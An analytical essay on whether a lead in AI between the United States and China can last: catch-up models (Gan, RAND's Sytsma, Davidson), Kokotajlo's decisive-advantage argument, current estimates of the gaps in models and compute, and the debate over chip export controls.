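A different calculation allows for diffusion between countries. Suppose the leader stops advancing. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, through its own research, and a fraction δ of whatever gap remains through copying, hiring and spying. The gap *G* then falls each month by

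*a* + δ*G*

This is the same as δ × (*G* + *a*/δ), so the quantity in brackets shrinks at a constant rate δ. It starts at *G*₀ + *a*/δ, where *G*₀ is the initial gap, and the follower draws level when it has fallen to *a*/δ. That takes

ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) ÷ δ months

With an initial gap of 12 units, *a* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the follower catches up in about 12 months, compared with 24 without diffusion. At the start the follower gains 1.7 units a month, of which 1.2 come from diffusion. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy, so closing the first six units takes a little over four months and closing the last six takes almost eight.

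The 12 units measure capability, not time. A follower that kept pace with the leader until the leader stopped was advancing 1.7 units a month, so it was about seven months behind (12 ÷ 1.7). A leader seven months ahead could therefore stop advancing for a year before the follower caught up.

If the leader slows down instead of stopping, and advances by *v* units a month, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*) ÷ δ. If *v* is one, the gap settles at five units. The follower never catches up, although it could do so in about seven months if the leader then stopped. In this model, copying alone reduces a lead but never eliminates it, which is a reason to question the claim that leads always erode through copying. The follower can overtake only if its own research becomes faster than the leader's total rate of progress.

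*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, applies this calculation to a possible agreement between the United States and China to pause the development of advanced AI. It starts with a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, which implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The six- and 12-month figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and small changes to them alter the result considerably. In the simple version of the formula, a 12-month catch-up implies a share of 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind.

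Gan then adds growth in compute. Both countries keep installing chips during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumed research, the faster it would advance. If compute doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the gap in capability has not changed. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, even without diffusion.

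Each country therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond, and must spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

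Gan chose the costs and the value of winning for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes after three years as planned and still finishes first. The more general result is that two leads of the same size can last for different lengths of time, depending on how many chips the follower has ready to use.

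In this model, protecting a lead delays the follower by only a few months. Halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

### What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

If progress is fast, a lead of a few months may amount to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In the original argument, the first project to build an AI system that can improve itself leaves everyone else behind. Critics replied that AI would probably spread gradually among many countries and companies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody would get far enough ahead.

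In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, accepts the comparison with the Industrial Revolution but rejects the conclusion. He argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years before. For example, he gives the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of winning if it were sent back to 1910. On this view, a 30-year lead was enough, so if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months would do.

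The table converts a lead in a period of fast progress into the equivalent lead in the Industrial Revolution.

| Lead | Progress 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 15 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

Kokotajlo gets this conversion wrong in his own example, where the leading project's advantage narrows from a year to six months. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but at the speeds he assumes, it would be 5 to 50 years. It would reach the necessary 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster than it was then.

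A project could get this far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets leads. Kokotajlo thinks leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. He also expects that investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years while it sold little. Britain failed to keep its machines at home, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more secrets than one project does. On these assumptions, he puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

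The military comparison is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo suggests that one ship of the *Dreadnought*'s type could have defeated the entire fleet it replaced, but Gilli and Gilli credit it with the firepower of only two or three older battleships. The comparison also assumes that the imaginary Germany of 1939 has already built its tanks and aircraft. A real country in the lead has to produce its new weapons, and the United States had only nine atomic bombs a year after its first test. If AI made research 100 times faster but factories only five times faster, a country with a four-month lead might have mostly designs rather than finished weapons.

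The conversion itself also has a problem, because a lead measured in time shrinks when shared progress speeds up. Suppose the leader has made 30 discoveries that the follower lacks, and each gains 10 a year. The follower is three years behind. Published research then accelerates, so that both gain 100 a year. The gap is still 30 discoveries, but the follower now needs less than four months to make that many. By Kokotajlo's conversion, four months at ten times the speed equals about three years at the old speed, so the leader is no further ahead than it was before the acceleration. To be 30 years ahead at the old speed, it would need 300 discoveries that the follower lacks.

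Kokotajlo accepted much of this objection in a later review of the essay. He wrote that if a project makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from published work, keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the 20th century. The argument can succeed only if the leader's private research speeds up much more than everyone else's.

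### The RAND model

Sytsma's model for RAND examines when that would happen. It follows a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of allies, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

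change in technology gap = *p* × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *q* × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

change in hardware gap = *r* × hardware gap + μ × income gap

*p*, *q* and *r* are the rates at which each gap would change on its own. At −0.14, a gap would halve in about five years, and at a positive rate it would keep growing. The Greek letters represent the effects of one gap on another. Developers learn from wider use of their AI (β), better AI spreads faster (ρ), and a richer country buys more hardware (μ). If a country's use of AI outgrows its hardware, the shortage holds it back.

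A lead can grow in three ways. The best known is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research and *p* is positive. In the second, which Sytsma calls a flywheel, use improves the technology and better technology increases use. This can widen a lead even if both gaps would shrink on their own, provided that β × ρ is greater than *p* × *q*. If each gap alone would shrink at 20% a year, values of β and ρ just above 0.2 are enough. In the third, the leader spends its higher income on more chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more.

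Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader's initial advantages lasted between three months and two years. Sytsma calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback keeps widening it until the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful time. To pick out the extreme cases, he counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years.

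| Length of initial advantage | Lead tended to shrink | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

Roughly 40 to 60% of the runs ended in a hundredfold gap. A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed the chance that it would shrink. In the remaining runs the lead was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

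Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Hardware drove the gap in 80 of the others. The flywheel drove it in only two, because growing use soon ran into a hardware shortage. According to Sytsma's own summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, though some runs with one took only three years.

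Sytsma also simulated a follower that responds once the leader is five times as rich. The stronger of two policies slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of those with one. The other policy, which limits how much other countries adopt the leader's AI, prevented the gap in 19% and less than 1% of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped most in the cases with an intelligence explosion, where the stronger policy could then prevent about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps.

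Sytsma concludes that weak early action works better than strong late action, but his results support this less generally than he suggests. Without an intelligence explosion, strengthening the first policy from weak to strong raised its success rate from 30% to 93% even when the follower waited for a fivefold gap. At full strength, the policy's timing made little difference within the early range. The model also assumes that a country with a fifth of the leader's income can restrict the leader's supply of chips, and it is unclear how it would do so.

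### What the RAND result depends on

The figure of 40 to 60% depends mainly on how often the simulations include an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew *p* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of the draws, or roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If one draw in five had been positive and nothing else had changed, the overall figure would have been about 20%.

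The top of that range comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, software might improve faster and faster even on a fixed stock of chips. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but Eth and Davidson calculate that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model is enough for progress to accelerate. They expect the limited computing power available for experiments and the length of training runs to slow this process, but not necessarily to stop it.

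They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training language models and about four for running them. That is a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation makes progress four times as fast, that half of the extra progress improves technology in the sense his model uses, and that the leader keeps a quarter of it from the follower:

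0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.50. The quarter is an assumption about how much a leader can keep to itself, which is a large part of what the model is meant to estimate.

Another important assumption is that AI can fully replace human labour. Sytsma reworks the equations for imperfect replacement and finds that it could either strengthen or weaken the effect of deployment. But he does not repeat the simulations, and the algebra covers only cases where AI and people can substitute for each other fairly easily. If some essential work still needs people, that work limits total output. If AI did 90% of every job instantly and a person had to do the rest, each worker could complete at most ten times as many jobs as before. For AI use alone to make one country 100 times as productive as a rival that had none, AI would have to take over at least 99% of the work. Better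 technology could widen the gap further by making people more productive at the remaining work.

The model also contains only two blocs, so nobody else can sell the follower chips, refuse them to the leader or change sides. Third countries have mattered a lot in earlier contests. A Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union the milling machines that the United States wanted to withhold, and a Dutch firm now makes the chipmaking machines that China cannot buy. Third countries might help either side, so it is hard to say whether leaving them out makes a lasting lead look more or less likely.

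Finally, gaps in the model close at fixed rates. Sytsma points out that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at a large but stable size. A follower would also have strong reasons to change its behaviour long before the gap became hundredfold, and the model does not include war, sabotage or new alliances.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

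In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers more than two countries and asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce almost everything without attacking anyone.

If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks AI and robots could change this, because a country could turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. In his illustration, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ has the following size after *t* years:

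*Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

If one country starts at size 2 and another at size 1, with *k* = 0.01, the larger is three times as big after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. The formula gives an infinite economy in year 50, so it cannot hold forever, but the argument only requires output to double every couple of years for a while. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

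Trade affects whether a lead grows. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries producing the other three quarters traded with one another, they would grow faster as a group. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold. He says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. A share of 25% cannot rise eightfold, but if the American economy grew eightfold relative to all the others, its share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

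No country makes everything it needs, and the United States could not produce advanced chips without ASML. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader whose economy doubled every year would soon recover, and it could reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually. But the countries it left behind could also benefit in some ways. When the Napoleonic blockade kept British yarn out of northern France, French spinning grew much faster than it otherwise would have.

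Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. They can buy access to an AI system and train another on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. The leader's companies would also compete to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. An American system might tell workers in a German factory how to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

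He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that seized power might make such an effort. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to do so against authoritarian countries, by extending their existing controls on AI chips. Members of such an alliance would have reason to worry that a majority of them could later do the same to the rest, though a shared ideology or a binding commitment might reassure them.

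A lead could also grow through control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled much of the rest could have a far larger economy than any on Earth. Forethought's essay treats space resources mainly as a way to make dominance permanent. They would create dominance only if a country with, say, 60% of world output could take more than 90% of them.

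In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter thinks Davidson overrates diffusion. The commenter argues that leaks would almost stop once AI systems did all the research, because no person would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. In this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest of the world unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade.

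That would stop the kind of leak that gave the Soviet Union the design of the American bomb, but customers would still learn from what they buy. A leader could prevent this only by selling less, which would leave it less income to spend on the hardware that, in Sytsma's model, keeps it ahead.

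## How large the American lead in AI is now

In their models, Gan, Sytsma and Davidson all assume the size of the initial lead. In late 2026, China's best AI models were about three to nine months behind America's, depending on who measured and how, and the United States had roughly seven times as much compute. It is much less clear which country uses AI more.

### The gap between the best models

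The shortest recent estimate of the American lead is 93 days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with proprietary ones, which customers can use only through the developer. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points.

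The size of the lag depends on when it is measured. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi in late October, less than eight weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, and published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, 64 days after Fable 5.1. The lag has grown by a day every day since Kimi's release and will keep growing until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model.

Raschka's method can also understate the follower's lag, because it measures the lag from the first proprietary model that scored at least as well. If the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 130 in June, a follower that scores 101 in August counts as only two months behind, even though it barely beats the January model.

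Estimates of the American lead are longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give a slightly shorter lag in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They write that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could.

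Part of the cybersecurity lag may be deliberate. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. Even so, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model could match Claude Mythos 5 in tests that required breaking into three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 five months before Kimi's weights came out.

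The choice of test also affects the measured gap in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the gap on unfamiliar work.

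In November, Dan Wang published an estimate that the American lead was six to nine months. This is a judgement about the two countries' laboratories rather than a test result, and it falls between the figures from public and secret tests. About six months is a reasonable middle estimate, and Raschka's three months is near the bottom of the plausible range.

All the test-based estimates leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 but did not put a model of the same class on general sale until June, so a lag counted from the public release is about two months shorter than one counted from April. Chinese laboratories also hold models back, and Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best ones proprietary, so comparisons based on open-weight models leave those out. Omitting the American models understates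 the American lead, and this probably outweighs the overstatement from omitting the Chinese ones, because American laboratories have more compute to spend on models they do not sell.

### How the gap has moved since 2023

In 2023 the best-known open-weight model, Llama 2 from the American company Meta, scored 39.9 on a combination of four tests compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open-weight models closed that gap only in July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1. In December 2024 a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

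Raschka's figures for the lag on the day each model's weights came out show no steady trend after that.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | Mid-2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 days |

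Estimates of the lag are steadier when averaged over several models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Most of the general catch-up had therefore happened by early 2025, and since then China has kept pace without closing the remaining gap.

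Chinese companies have kept pace unevenly. Between late July and late October 2026 they released only smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released stronger ones. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, says people in the industry had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap between open-weight and proprietary models from 12 points to three on one widely used index, about two weeks before Fable 5.2 came out.

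### Compute

Wang's sevenfold ratio agrees with Epoch AI's estimates from customs records and Chinese production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

The ratio depends on how computing power is counted. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one, according to Epoch AI. Counted by owner rather than location, Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI's figure excludes smuggled chips. The methods differ too much to show how fast the gap is growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new capacity added to the total each quarter doubles every nine months,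 so China has to add a great deal just to keep its share.

China's own chips cannot yet supply that growth. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from the American company Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range.

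Huawei's main obstacle in the next two years is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Much of the memory Huawei has used came from South Korea, through stockpiles and smuggling. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. Epoch AI expects them to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

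Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, objects that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy of linking many weak chips into one large system. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best this way. Linking chips makes better use of them but does not increase the number Huawei can make, and the 4% figure already counts every chip.

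### Adoption

Adoption is the hardest of the three leads to measure. A paper published in June by Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors, described in Chow (2026), puts the United States ahead in chips and data centres and China ahead in energy and applications of AI. Li credits China's cheap open-weight models with spreading AI through its economy, and thinks China could end American dominance in 10 to 20 years.

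Price may explain less than Li suggests. Moonshot charges as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A firm with its own hardware can run an open-weight model without buying access from the developer, but it still has to pay for chips and electricity.

By revenue, however, China is far behind. Its six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. But revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because free downloads of them bring in nothing and OpenAI and Anthropic sell to much of the world. Attitudes also favour China, where 84% of respondents to a Stanford survey cited by Wang were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

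None of these figures measures how many firms have changed the way they work, which was the kind of adoption that mattered in Ding's cases. China's strength in manufacturing makes it plausible that China leads in using AI in factories. The evidence that either country leads across the whole economy, including hospitals, banks and offices, is weak.

### How China keeps up with less compute

Chinese models trail American ones by less than China's shortage of compute would suggest. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a sevenfold advantage would be worth about 10 to 20 months. Chinese laboratories must therefore be getting more out of each chip, or using chips left out of the sevenfold ratio.

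Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute might stay close to them. One way is to copy published ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. Much of the benefit comes from knowing that a method works, as it did for Soviet bomb designers. But American laboratories read Chinese papers too, and a follower that understood a new method at once might still need three months to train a model with it.

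American open-weight models probably help China little at present, because the best of them is about three months behind Kimi. They could have helped more in 2024, when Llama 3.1 was in the lead.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower more than the leader. DeepSeek used it to pass on the abilities of its R1 model to smaller ones. A version with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output are enough to train these smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a laboratory needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled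 models tend to do worse on tasks outside the tests their makers trained them for.

The events of autumn 2026 were a rough test of whether Chinese models depend on distillation. American companies had strengthened their defences against it, and the lull in Chinese releases followed. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro then disproved the dependence, and reports that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to its own design innovations. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot could have used data gathered before the defences improved. One good model after a three-month gap is therefore not enough to settle the question.

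Hiring skilled workers did much to spread British spinning and ironmaking abroad, but in AI it probably helps the leader. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some return with their knowledge, but more talent seems to move to the United States than away from it.

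The remaining channels supply compute itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. The estimate combines court cases and news reports about chips that went missing abroad with evidence on how many dealers were selling them in China.

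Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a wide range for the amount, from the equivalent of 670,000 H100s to nine million. The lower figure would match the compute of all the chips smuggled into China, and the upper one would be more than four times the compute inside the country. If the true amount is near the upper figure, rented chips explain more of China's progress than distillation does, and the sevenfold ratio greatly overstates the American advantage.

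### The dispute over chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but by February 2026 it had begun to license exports of chips just below the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) sets out the conditions, which include a cap on total shipments to China at half the equivalent shipments to American users.

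In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the United States should close the gaps in its controls by acting against smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and by tightening limits on chipmaking equipment. According to a study it cites, stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods. It hopes the result will be a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

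That range is close to what Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb gives for an elevenfold advantage. Anthropic's forecast is therefore plausible if the controls close nearly every channel, which is much harder than closing some of them. Chinese laboratories also distil Anthropic's models, which gives the company another commercial reason to favour the controls. Nvidia, which has lobbied to sell China more chips, has an obvious interest in looser controls.

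The main argument against the controls is that they speed up China's shift to domestic substitutes. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, warns that Chinese customers and programmers will grow used to domestic chips and software, and that Nvidia may find the market closed even if Washington later eases the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

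Beijing's behaviour weakens this argument. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. In early 2026 Nvidia made about 250,000 of its more powerful H200 chips for Chinese customers, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, according to the Washington think tank IFP. A government that turns away foreign chips it could buy would probably support domestic ones even without the American controls. Anthropic adds that China's large state chip programmes began years before the controls.

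Large-scale sales would also help China much sooner than substitutes could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times Huawei's expected output for the year. Astral Codex Ten quotes an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and only about twice as much if it also sold China a more advanced chip.

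For the rest of this decade, the controls will almost certainly deprive China of more compute than they lead it to create. Their longer-term effect is harder to judge. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones, but a protected home market could shorten that time, as Napoleon's blockade did for French spinning. The controls could therefore lengthen the American lead in the 2020s but help to end it in the 2030s.

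In May 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Anthropic wanted that gap closed. How much closing it would slow Chinese laboratories depends on how much compute they rent, which cloud companies have not published.

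## How governments, companies and critics use the historical cases

The dispute over chip exports is partly about history. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, defended sales to China by citing the country that took the most advantage of electricity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants American laboratories to guard their secrets, compares AI with the atomic bomb. Speeches and essays like theirs are good evidence of what people infer from the past and which policies they hope to support, though they are unreliable about the past itself.

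### A lead that decides everything

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of a technology lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. The coalition's ground attack lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

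Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's was in the Gulf War. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years does equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, but one year equals only ten. The present American lead of three to nine months would equal two and a half to seven and a half years. He adds that a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself rapidly, but that claim rests on his forecast of AI progress, not on the Gulf War.

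Iraq also bought most of its weapons abroad, and it had endured more than five weeks of bombing before the ground attack began. The war is good evidence of how much a technology lead of decades helps in combat, but the United States had no such lead over the Soviet Union, the rival that was trying to keep up with it.

Aschenbrenner concludes that American laboratories must keep out Chinese spies and that democracies need a "healthy lead". He argues that the United States could pause for six months to make its AI safe if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. It could also use its lead to impose safety rules on other countries. His precedent is the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build a bomb. But the United States had lost its atomic monopoly in 1949, and it drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the Soviet Union. The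 treaty is therefore a precedent for an agreement between armed rivals, which Aschenbrenner considers fanciful for AI.

American officials tend to use history more briefly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government promises to win the AI race "just like we won the space race" and calls for less regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements, including one by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect control of military AI.

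The most developed official comparison is the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the way industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council, which advises the president, asks whether AI will cause a second one. It also describes how the Trump administration is pursuing American dominance through faster innovation, new infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the comparison in April.

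The Council's own figures make a second divergence look less certain than its paper's title suggests. By Comin and Mestieri's figures, the ratio of Western incomes to those elsewhere grew by only about 0.7% a year between 1820 and 2000. The Council lists a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add 7% to output in ten years. That would match the old pace if one country made all the gains and kept making them for generations, but the forecast is for the whole world. The Council mostly leaves aside AI that could do every human task, though gaps might grow fastest in that case.

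The first Great Divergence separated a group of countries from the rest, but the leader of that group changed. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, while both were far ahead of Asia. This history gives a country good reason to adopt AI early, but less reason to expect that the first leader will stay ahead.

### Leads that soon fade

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader in AI helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and said little about how it had built it, but the release proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

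Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted much longer, and attribute this to factories, capital and tacit knowledge. They say AI spreads through published papers, online access to models and the hiring of researchers. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, because chipmakers use ASML's EUV machines to print the chips that train the best models. They partly allow for this in their advice, since they think a lasting lead would come from chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation. Meanwhile, they want governments to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI, as governments do for medicines or cars.

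In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri criticizes the belief that a country should win first and make safety rules later. He identifies three assumptions behind it: that a burst of unregulated development produces a durable lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

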